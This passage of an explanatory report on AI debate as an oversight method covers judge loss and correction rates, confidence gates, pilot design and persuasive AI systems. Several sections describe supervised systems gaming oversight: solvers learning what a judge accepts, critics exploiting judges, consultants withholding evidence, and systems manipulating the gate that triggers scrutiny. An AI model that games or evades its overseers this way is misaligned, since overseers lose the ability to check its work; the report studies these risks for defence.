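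There were two main types of failure. In about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes, the judge had used the tool to check a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the tool rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not a dispute, so the tool should have replied "not addressed". It replied "no" instead, which made the honest debater look unreliable.

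In the other type, which accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a "yes", and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. In the tenant's case, a judge might confirm that notices must reach the landlord's address and choose "no", even though the posting clause determines when notice takes effect.

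The result for 20 queries is encouraging but weak. A judge who was wrong 1.9% of the time would make no mistakes in 39 debates almost half the time, so this doesn't show that 20 queries were better than none. Even at 5.3%, the error rate with five queries, a judge would make no mistakes in about 12% of such samples.

A tool that returned the relevant passage could prevent many failures of the first type, because the judge could see what the passage did and didn't cover. For the second type, the judge could write down before each query how a "yes" or a "no" would affect the verdict, and skip any query that would make no difference. The experiment tested neither change. Anyone adding a tool should compare the same debate with and without it, because a judge who checks the wrong claims can still be misled by a few accurate answers.

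### Training a judge to resist and to accept

Training takes more resources than any other defence and can easily produce a judge that rejects every argument. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models argue about trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it led to more right answers later in the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using a balanced mix of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it.

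In one test, Llama 3.1 70B lost 45.5% of its right answers and corrected 61.5% of its wrong ones before training. Balanced training reduced losses to 19.6% and raised corrections to 68.7%. Training only on resistance reduced corrections to 13.7% without preventing losses on average, perhaps because some of the resulting models refused to answer.

The balanced training seems to have taught models something close to the confidence rule. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether a trained 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The two log-probabilities had equal and opposite weights, so the prediction depended on the log-odds between the answers. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect.

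*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) includes an example that shows the risk of training only for resistance. The question is whether the Golden State Warriors basketball team is from San Francisco, and the supposedly misleading argument includes the team's move there in 1962. In the response used for training, the model answers "yes" and dismisses the argument as a persuasion tactic, even though the argument supports that answer. A judge trained on such examples could learn to label arguments as manipulation without reading them properly.

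In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) compared a cautious prompt with both kinds of training. Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge or safety, then read three messages arguing for a different answer. The messages were false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Questions | Defence | Right at first | Loss rate | Correction rate | Right afterwards |
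|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 63% |
| Knowledge | Cautious prompt | 37.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 64% |
| Knowledge | Training to resist | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 43% |
| Knowledge | Balanced training | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% | 66% |
| Safety | None | 72.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% | 24% |
| Safety | Cautious prompt | 72.0% | 81.1% | 87.3% | 38% |
| Safety | Training to resist | 90.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 90% |
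| Safety | Balanced training | 89.0% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 84% |

Tan and colleagues recommend balanced training, which taught the model to tell good arguments from bad ones on safety questions. But training the model to resist persuasion produced more right final answers on those questions, because it was already right 90% of the time and changing its answer could rarely help. On knowledge questions, where the model was usually wrong, training it to resist was the worst choice. Even after balanced training, the model abandoned almost three quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to recognise a false argument.

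Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that balanced training does not reliably solve the problem. They trained four small open models to withstand a user who merely insisted on a wrong answer, to accept a reference note with real evidence, or to do both. For Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, training against pressure lowered the loss rate by 32.9 points and the correction rate by about 50 points. By the test above, this improves overall accuracy only if the model alone is right more than about 60% of the time.

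Training for both goals together still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3 8B did worst, with failures on three of the four datasets. It had resisted pressure fairly well before training, so a judge that already has a low loss rate may be better off without it. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drove both behaviours, which may explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

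These experiments trained models to respond to one speaker, while a debate judge has to compare two. A developer could adapt the method by training on debates with known answers, including some where the judge's first answer was right and some where it was wrong. The test questions should come from subjects left out of the training. Rewarding the judge for checking would also make sense, since Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate in the two pairings where judges largely stopped checking.

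If training the judge is impractical, letting the first debater answer the critic may give some of the same protection. In their 2026 experiment on training with debate, Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened a judge and added this rebuttal. The model trained with that judge became almost as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The weakened judge without the rebuttal was much less robust. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from rebuttals when they tested judges on fixed sets of problems, so it is worth measuring losses and corrections with and without the rebuttal.

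## Choosing which questions get assistance

Skipping the debate on questions the judge already answers well protects those answers with fewer resources than any of these defences. A gate is a rule for deciding, question by question, whether to use assistance or keep the judge's own answer. If only accuracy matters, the judge should get assistance exactly when its expected accuracy without assistance is below the break-even accuracy, c/(c + h).

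### A workload of 1,000 questions

Suppose a judge answering 1,000 questions alone gets 95% of the 700 easy ones right and 55% of the 300 hard ones. A debate corrects 43% of its wrong answers and overturns 13% of its right ones, roughly the rates for mainstream judges in the COVID-19 debates. At these rates, debate improves accuracy only on questions where the judge alone is right less than about 77% of the time, so only the hard questions should go to debate.

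| Policy | Easy questions right (of 700) | Hard questions right (of 300) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 665 | 165 | 830 |
| Debate on every question | 594 | 202 | 795 |
| Debate on the hard questions only | 665 | 202 | 867 |
| Gate that misroutes a fifth of each group | 651 | 194 | 845 |

On the hard questions, debate turns about 21 right answers into wrong ones and corrects 58 wrong ones. On the easy questions, it turns about 86 right answers into wrong ones and corrects only 15, because the judge had only 35 wrong answers to begin with. Debating every question therefore lowers the number of right answers by 35, while debating only the hard ones raises it by 37. (These totals come from unrounded figures.)

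No real gate sorts questions perfectly. One that mistakenly sends 140 easy questions to debate and leaves 60 hard ones to the judge alone still gains 15 right answers over the judge answering everything alone. If it misrouted slightly more than a third of each group, the gain would disappear. Errors on easy questions lose more right answers in total because there are more easy questions. Misrouting 10% of the easy group loses about 7 right answers, while misrouting 10% of the hard group misses about 4 that debate would have added.

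The example assumes that debate overturns the same share of right answers on easy questions as on hard ones, which probably exaggerates the harm. If the loss rate on easy questions were about 2.3%, losses and corrections would cancel out, and a gate would save money but not improve accuracy. Loss rates were that low in one experiment by Li and colleagues, in which three copies of Qwen3 8B, a small reasoning model, discussed difficult competition mathematics. About 95% of their majority answers were right beforehand. The discussion overturned 6 of 1,256 right majorities and corrected 7 of 40 wrong ones. But no copy had to defend a wrong answer, as one side must in most judged debates, so a judge may well lose more right answers. The loss rate on easy questions is the first thing to measure, because it determines whether a gate can improve accuracy at all.

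### Sorting questions by the judge's confidence

Nobody knows in advance how accurate the judge will be on a new question, so a gate has to use a proxy, most obviously the confidence the judge reports before seeing any arguments. Rahman and colleagues published loss and correction rates for three levels of initial confidence, with mainstream and sceptical judges combined. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

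| Initial confidence (0–100) | Debates | Right before | Losses | Corrections | Right after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 40) | 60 | 34 (57%) | 4 | 16 | 46 (77%) | +20 |
| Moderate (40–70) | 159 | 89 (56%) | 18 | 35 | 106 (67%) | +11 |
| Strong (over 70) | 229 | 160 (70%) | 21 | 23 | 162 (71%) | +1 |

Judges with low confidence gained 20 points of accuracy from debate, and judges with strong confidence gained about 1. Skipping the debate whenever confidence was strong would have reduced the number of debates from 448 to 219 and the number of right answers from 314 to 312. It would not have improved accuracy because even the most confident judges started slightly below their break-even accuracy of 72%.

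Judges with low and moderate confidence started with almost the same accuracy, but the low-confidence group gained nearly twice as much. Judges corrected 62% of their wrong answers when their confidence was low, 50% when it was moderate and 33% when it was strong. A rule that chose which questions get assistance using starting accuracy and a single pair of rates for all judges would not account for this difference.

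The same rule would have helped more with consultancy. After hearing a consultant, strongly confident judges' correct answers fell from 161 to 149 out of 235, while the other judges' rose from 114 to 120 out of 213. Providing a consultant only to the less confident judges would have produced 281 correct answers, compared with 275 for judges alone and 269 with a consultant on every question. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

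The contrast between 20 points and 1 probably overstates how well confidence predicts the gain from assistance, since the 20-point figure comes from only 60 debates. When Carro and colleagues split their human judges by initial confidence, the less confident half gained only about 4 points more than the more confident half, and the difference was not significant at any of the three cut-offs they tried.

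Confidence can also be used after the debate to decide which verdicts to accept and which to pass to an expert. In the same experiment, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time but made up only 27.6% of the total, so an expert would have had to handle nearly three quarters of the questions.

### Gates tested with AI systems

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between debating every question and debating only some. The task was to classify pairs of statements from student essays by whether one supports, attacks or has no direct relation to the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gave a probability for each label. Two copies of it then argued for the two most likely labels, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the verdict.

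Debate on all 2,407 pairs changed 249 labels for the better and 236 for the worse. On the 332 pairs where the first model was least certain, it changed 84 for the better and 48 for the worse. That leaves 165 changes for the better and 188 for the worse on the other 2,075 pairs. The net gain on the uncertain pairs is unlikely to be due to chance, so it is good evidence that debate helped there. The evidence that debate did harm on the other pairs is weaker, because a net loss of that size could be due to chance.

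This was multi-agent classification rather than supervision of a stronger model, since the judge was the strongest model involved. Some of the gain may have come simply from passing uncertain cases to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored a macro-F1 of 0.578, gated debate scored 0.585, and debate on everything scored 0.561. Baba and Chudziak did not test whether gated debate's 0.007 lead over Gemini alone was significant, and they chose the threshold on the same essays they used to report the result.

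The better threshold also depended on the measure. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 increased the number of debates from 332 to 1,160, because the first model's probabilities were bunched together. Macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, fell from 0.585 to 0.571, while a version of F1 that weights labels by frequency rose from 0.672 to 0.680. Only 42 pairs in the test set were attacks, so a few verdicts on them could noticeably change macro-F1. Someone who cared about the total number of correct labels might have preferred the higher threshold.

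A gate can also use signs other than confidence. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer a question, argue against its own answer and report its confidence. A small neural network then used 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, to decide whether several copies of the model should debate the question. The researchers trained the network on two other sets of questions and compared it with an existing method that calls for debate whenever confidence is below 0.8.

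| Questions | Alone | Debate on everything | Confidence gate | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6% | 81.9% | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Exams in many subjects | 86.8% | 89.5% | 88.3% | 89.2% |
| School mathematics | 71.3% | 76.4% | 72.6% | 84.8% |

On school mathematics, debating every question would have corrected 19.1 wrong answers per 100 questions and made 14.0 correct answers wrong. The learned gate kept 16.2 of those corrections and allowed 2.7 of the losses. This may overstate how well the gate works, because the researchers capped answers at 512 tokens, so some of the mistakes may have been unfinished calculations, which are easy to recognise. On the medical questions, the gate kept 7.1 of 11.9 possible corrections and allowed 1.7 of 6.6 losses. Accuracy was about the same as when every question was debated, but the gate used roughly a third of the tokens. On the multi-subject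 exams, it missed about half of the corrections. Fan and colleagues suggest that wrong answers to short factual questions sound fluent and show few signs of doubt.

The closest test to real oversight is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which an AI fact-checker and human raters judged the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI searched the web and gave up to 50 verdicts on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

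Here the AI system's answer is the default and people provide the assistance, but the rule is still to switch only where the alternative is more accurate. The researchers picked the threshold from those that scored best on the same sentences used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

### When keeping the first answer costs more

A gate that rarely calls for help can prevent losses but forfeit more corrections. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, three copies of one model answered exam questions, read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds. In 6,925 such debates, the majority went from right to wrong 253 times. The researchers then replayed the 6,525 debates among open models, keeping the first majority answer each time. That policy would have prevented 251 losses and forfeited 804 corrections, lowering accuracy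 by about 8.5 points. It would be worthwhile only if a loss mattered at least 3.2 times as much as a correction.

This result agrees with the break-even rule. The three models that supplied almost all of these debates started with about half of their majority answers right. That implies a loss rate of about 8%, a correction rate of about 24% and a break-even accuracy of roughly 75%. The models started below that level, so debate was the right policy on average. A judge with the same rates who started at 95% would have lost accuracy.

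Li and colleagues also tried keeping first answers only for models that seemed prone to losing accuracy. Before any debate, they measured how often each model changed its answer when challenged. They then tuned a gate to decide when to keep first answers, using all but one of the models, and tested it on the one left out. The gate never kept a first answer, because no setting that did so improved accuracy on the tuning models.

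A simpler rule restored the first majority answer whenever the first round of debate changed it. On a separate set of 1,255 debates with many losses, the rule prevented 74 losses but undid 56 corrections. All 74 prevented losses came from four models, which also accounted for 49 of the undone corrections. The rule only did harm for the other models, undoing 7 corrections.

Predicting losses is easier than deciding what to do about them. In a set of smaller runs, disagreement among the copies' first answers was a good warning of a loss. When a debate that overturned a correct majority was compared with one that preserved it, the overturned panel had disagreed more at the start about 88% of the time. But early disagreement also came before many corrections, so a gate that skipped every divided panel would prevent those too. A gate should therefore predict corrections minus losses, because predicting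 only the risk of a loss can lead to the wrong policy.

### How a gate can fail

A gate that provides assistance only when confidence is low leaves confident mistakes uncorrected. In the debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, judges gave 165 wrong first answers, 69 of them with strong confidence. Debate corrected 23 of those 69, and skipping confident judges would have prevented all 23 corrections. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often had confidence scores as high as those of right ones, which helps explain why the confidence gate in their comparison captured only part of the benefit of debate.

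Asking the stronger model for its own answer, and holding a debate only when that answer differs from the judge's, can catch some confident mistakes. Suppose the 700 easy questions in the first example have two options, and the stronger model is also right on 95% of them, with mistakes unrelated to the judge's. The two answers will differ on about 67 questions, and the judge will be right on only half of those. With the same loss and correction rates as before, debating those 67 gains about 10 right answers, whereas debating all 700 loses 71. The gain shrinks if the two make the same mistakes, because questions on which they agree are not debated.

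Poor calibration is a different problem and often an easier one. If a judge is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the gate can still work as long as the threshold uses the measured 70%. Recalibration doesn't help when the confidence score fails to rank questions. If answers given with 90% confidence are right no more often than those given with 60%, and debate affects both groups alike, moving the threshold changes how many questions are debated but doesn't improve the selection.

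The threshold changes when losses and corrections don't count equally. In the 1,000-question example, the hard questions should still go to debate if each loss counts as much as two corrections. If a loss counts for more than about 2.7 corrections, the judge should answer even the hard questions alone.

When the judge approves or rejects proposed answers, the harm from a mistake also depends on the verdict. Suppose a judge has approved 100 solutions, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. Critiques then lead it to reject 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. Accuracy falls by 3 points, but if one wrong approval does as much harm as ten wrong rejections, the critiques have prevented 60 units of harm and caused 9. A gate could therefore call the critic only when the judge is about to approve something, and let rejections stand. This fits the results of Elasky and colleagues. In the three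 pairings where debate helped, it reduced the rate of wrong approvals by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy and left the rate of wrong rejections about the same.

The most serious failure for oversight occurs when the supervised system can influence the gate that decides which questions get assistance. If a judge reads a proposed solution before reporting confidence, a polished solution can raise that confidence and avoid scrutiny. Training with a gate that looks for hedging words, like the one in *iMAD*, could teach a model to stop hedging. The gate in the fact-checking study depends on the AI system's own confidence, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that future systems might sabotage the rating process. None of these experiments included a system trying to get past the gate.

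When the task allows it, the judge should record an answer and a confidence level before seeing anything the supervised system wrote. It also helps to send a random share of the questions the judge answers without assistance for a more thorough check. If the judge normally errs on 5% of these questions, checking about 185 answers gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. The system must not be able to predict which questions will be checked.

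### Cheaper help for weak and strong judges

A gate can trigger a single critique instead of a full debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend this for judging finished answers, since later speeches did not improve verdicts in their experiments. This still requires a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks the critique. The researchers advise comparing critic and judge on one's own questions before relying on debate. On their mathematics problems, a critique helped the Qwen3.5 35B judge but not the much weaker Qwen3 4B.

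For very weak judges, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) replaced competition with cooperation. Two AI systems that had reached different answers looked for the premise or step on which they disagreed. Over up to five turns, each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then read the exchange and gave a verdict.

The researchers tested this on 620 very difficult exam questions, keeping only those on which exactly one of the two systems was right. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B were the judges. The table shows average accuracy.

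| Source of the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Answer of the more accurate consultant | 64.6% |

Judges who are right only 20% of the time alone have few correct answers to lose, so each of these kinds of help improves their accuracy. With debate, they scored about as well as if they had chosen between the two proposed answers at random. Collaborative resolution did much better, but the judges contributed almost nothing to it, accepting the systems' answer on 605 of the 607 questions where the two systems reached agreement. Always accepting the more accurate consultant's answer would have scored slightly higher than collaborative resolution.

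The advantage also depended on the strength of the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, collaborative resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think that stronger judges can learn from conflict between the two sides. They also assume that the consultants are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on a wrong answer. Collaboration helps a weak judge get right answers when the advisers are trustworthy, but it offers little protection against advisers who might mislead, since the judge approves nearly everything they agree on.

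Evidence may help human judges more than arguments do. Jain and colleagues gave raters various kinds of help with the sentences the AI fact-checker was unsure about. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. When they saw two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate, they were no more accurate than without help and significantly less accurate than with the evidence alone. This matches the earlier reading-comprehension experiments, in which quotations seemed to help judges and arguments did not.

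Splitting the results by whether the fact-checker's verdict was right shows why. With the evidence alone, raters improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did no worse on those it had misjudged (64.0% compared with 61.5% unaided). Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy on the first group to 86%, but made raters significantly less accurate on the second than they were unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety research, similarly warns that a person given a persuasive explanation may simply defer to the assistant.

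Deciding only the 280 uncertain sentences by a vote among raters who saw the evidence brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. By a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy on all the sentences without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A threshold set for inexperienced judges can therefore become wrong as they improve.

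### Running a pilot

A pilot on labelled questions can show whether a gate is worth using and where to set it.

1. Draw a random sample from the real workload and obtain reliable answers, for example from experts. A sample made up of hard questions would give no information about losses on easy ones.
2. Have the judge answer every question alone and record its confidence. For a model, the share of repeated answers that agree can replace a stated confidence.
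3. Run the assistance on every question in the sample, including those the judge seems sure of. With a model, use a separate conversation.
4. Divide half of the sample into three or four bands of confidence, and count losses and corrections in each.
5. Choose the bands in which corrections outweigh losses by enough to cover the cost of the assistance.
6. Fix the rule, then test it on the other half.

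The following invented results are for 500 questions used to set the threshold.

| Confidence | Questions | Right alone | Losses | Corrections | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | 90 | 47 | 6 | 19 | +13 |
| 60–80% | 80 | 56 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| 80–95% | 130 | 115 | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| Over 95% | 200 | 194 | 8 | 2 | −6 |

The judge alone gets 412 right. Assistance on every question would raise that to 419, and assistance only in the lowest two bands would raise it to 428. The case for assisting in the lowest band is strong, because chance alone would produce a split as uneven as its 19 corrections to 6 losses less than 2% of the time. The case for the second band is less clear, because a split of 10 to 7 could easily be luck and the 80 extra debates would add only three right answers. If each loss counted as much as two corrections, assistance would do net harm in the second band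 but still help in the lowest. Narrower bands would contain too few changed answers to guide the choice, even though they would look more precise.

The held-out half is needed because the best of several thresholds will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it, even if assistance has no real effect. On the held-out questions, the experimenter should compare the gated policy with the judge alone, with assistance on every question, and with accepting the stronger model's answer. The gated policy and the judge alone can differ only on questions the gate sends for help, so the number of those questions determines how large this half must be. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gain like the one in the lowest band, the experimenter would need about 100 of them, which means about 570 held-out questions from the same workload. A pilot that splits 1,000 questions evenly leaves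 500, which is slightly too few. If the held-out result is unclear, labelling more questions will settle it better than adjusting the threshold again.

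## Repeating the test when the AI systems become more persuasive

A pilot measures one judge with one set of AI systems, and a later model may argue better for both right and wrong answers. In the 1,000-question example, debate corrected 43% of wrong answers and overturned 13% of right ones, so it broke even where the judge alone was right 77% of the time. If new debaters raise the correction rate to 55% and the overturn rate to 20%, debate adds almost 14 points instead of 12 on the hard questions, where the judge alone is right 55% of the time. But the break-even accuracy falls to 73%, so a gate that still sends debate the questions the judge alone gets right 75% of the time lowers accuracy on them. On the easy questions, which the judge alone gets right 95% of the time, debate lowers accuracy by 16 points instead of 10.

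Break-even accuracy falls when the loss rate grows by a larger proportion than the correction rate. If the correction rate grows by the larger proportion, the old threshold is too strict and the gate withholds useful help.

No experiment seems to track how often judges switch from a correct answer to a wrong one as debaters improve. The closest experiments either use judges who know little at the start or have a single AI system argue without an opponent.

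### Stronger debaters over hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that debate benefits from persuasive debaters. As in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges could not read the stories and relied on arguments and verified quotations. People who saw only the question and two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. The 60% comes from a separate batch of questions, but that is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between answering alone and debate. Model judges scored 48% alone, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate.

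To vary persuasiveness without training, the researchers had a model write up to 32 versions of a speech and a second model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. They then ranked 20 debaters in a tournament by how often they won, regardless of which answer they defended. When each debater faced a copy of itself, model judges were more accurate with the higher-ranked debaters. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because choosing the most convincing speech improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones.

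A smaller test with human judges partly matched this result. They were less accurate with the weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with GPT-4 Turbo. But their accuracy was very similar with the two weaker models, even though those models ranked far apart in the tournament, so a ranking based on model judges is a poor guide to how much a debater will sway people.

Khan and colleagues also read all 161 wrong verdicts that people gave in the main test and coded their causes. A verdict could have several causes. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts in each protocol that had each of the main causes.

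| Cause | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| It did not answer its opponent's arguments | 26% | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the transcript or overlooked evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | – | 74% |
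| The judge trusted such a consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

These causes help explain the opposite trends. Most mistakes in debate involved a weak case for the truth, which a better debater would strengthen. In consultancy, most involved evidence that the consultant withheld, and a better consultant may withhold it more skilfully. But on a known item, the judge doesn't need the right side's quotations to find the answer, so a stronger debater on that side adds little, while a stronger case for the wrong answer can still mislead the judge.

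An appendix to the same paper covers judges whose accuracy alone was high enough for debate to lower it. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, with nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of the ten, it scored lower with debate than with the best of several ways of answering alone, though picking the best of several methods makes the comparison somewhat unfair to debate. Claude 2 also gained nothing from judging GPT-4 debaters on exam questions. Khan and colleagues did not vary persuasiveness in these tests. Kenton and colleagues varied it in 2024 and found that stronger debaters barely changed average accuracy when nothing was hidden. However, the average can stay steady even if judges abandon more right answers, as long as they correct equally many more wrong ones.

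### Training AI systems to win

Training can change a debater more than picking the best of several drafts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama 3 8B on hidden stories of the same kind. They also trained the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts, partly because the original version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Training the debater raised its win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 points more accurate. Training consultants raised the share of verdicts they won from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend. So the decline that Khan and colleagues saw in consultancy isn't inevitable, and it may depend on how readily the judge agrees with whoever is speaking.

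Most of debate's advantage over consultancy in this experiment did not require the debaters to respond to each other. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant. Averaging its verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised its accuracy to 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised its accuracy to 75%, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. Debate reached 77%, so seven of the nine points came from hearing a case for each answer. The judge was as accurate in debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for rebuttal, as in debates with two. Still, its accuracy increased with training only in debate.

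The trained consultants had also learned habits that suited one judge. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the original judge, but the consultants' had a correlation of only 0.51. A consultant's loss rate with one judge may therefore be a poor predictor of its loss rate with another.

In their 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues measured a fixed judge's reliability throughout training. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the one-speech format, the judge read only the solution. The two-speech format added a critique, and the three-speech format also added the solver's rebuttal. Their weakened judge could not reason before answering and had to write fewer than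 50 words.

| What the judge read | Reliability of the normal judge | Reliability of the weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Fell steadily | Least stable |
| Solution and critique | Held steady for much longer | More stable |
| Solution, critique and rebuttal | No better than with the critique alone | Most stable |

With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's reliability fell about as fast as the normal judge's did with a critique, but it started lower.

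The first row matters for anyone whose judge approves or rejects an AI system's answers. Nobody argued with the judge in that format, yet the judge became less reliable as the solver learned what it would accept. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Unassisted accuracy on this kind of task therefore depends on the model that wrote the answers, so the baseline needs to be measured again for each new model.

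The judge can also get worse without a clear drop in the accuracy of the model being trained. When the researchers told both the solver and the critic to mislead the weakened judge, training still brought the solver to about the same peak accuracy as before, but the judge was less reliable. Researchers therefore have to check the judge's verdicts directly against known answers.

Other experiments give less reason to expect debate to keep working as models improve. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the study's problems were too easy for the model, which led the researchers to limit the model's reasoning. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four games that imitate oversight. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeded most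 often at a given gap in skill, but success rates fell in every game as the supervised system became stronger.

### One-sided conversations with people

The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion have no opposing side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. AI systems moved that rating about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, several of them world champions, moved it 8.3 points.

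The AI systems' advantage came from the amount of information they supplied. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the length and speed of human messages, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Across the groups, persuasiveness was more closely related to the number of factual claims than to the number of accurate ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims.

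A word limit may not hold persuasion constant when a new model replaces an old one, because the new model may fit more claims into the same 150 words. Those claims can be just as accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the chatbots in an earlier study, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. Fact-checking may therefore not reveal that a model has become more persuasive.

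Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked whether the truth has an advantage in persuading people. They had 3,996 Americans each talk to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
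|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, neither arguing for the theories nor arguing against them had a consistent advantage. With it, GPT-4o's persuasion towards the theories fell by roughly two-thirds, partly because the model declined to argue for them in 15% of conversations. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and belief fell by 14 points. But a model can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. In the quarter of GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 5 to 12 points. Debaters who may use only verified quotations can mislead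 a judge in the same way.

Neither experiment involved known items. Policy questions have no agreed right answer, and Costello and colleagues chose theories that people were undecided about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closer. They recorded people's answers to reasoning questions, and how confident people were, before an AI adviser argued for an assigned answer. People were harder to persuade when they had been more confident. Their first conversation was about one of their most confident answers, and the adviser still overturned 61% of the right answers it opposed and 81% of the wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.083). These were not known items either, because the researchers had picked questions that people got right only about half the time.

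The adviser also misled people more often when it had a better record. On questions they were unsure about, it persuaded them of a wrong answer 96% of the time after feedback had shown it to be right in four conversations, compared with 71% when it had been right half the time. A human judge's loss rate can therefore rise as the judge comes to trust a system, even if the system doesn't change.

Model judges can also reverse judgments they seemed sure of. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models that handle both images and text judged candidate answers. After reading a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the candidates they had called "definitely incorrect", compared with 10% after text that gave no support for the answer. Explanations written to persuade were no more effective than plain ones. A new model might therefore reduce judges'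 accuracy further just by explaining things better.

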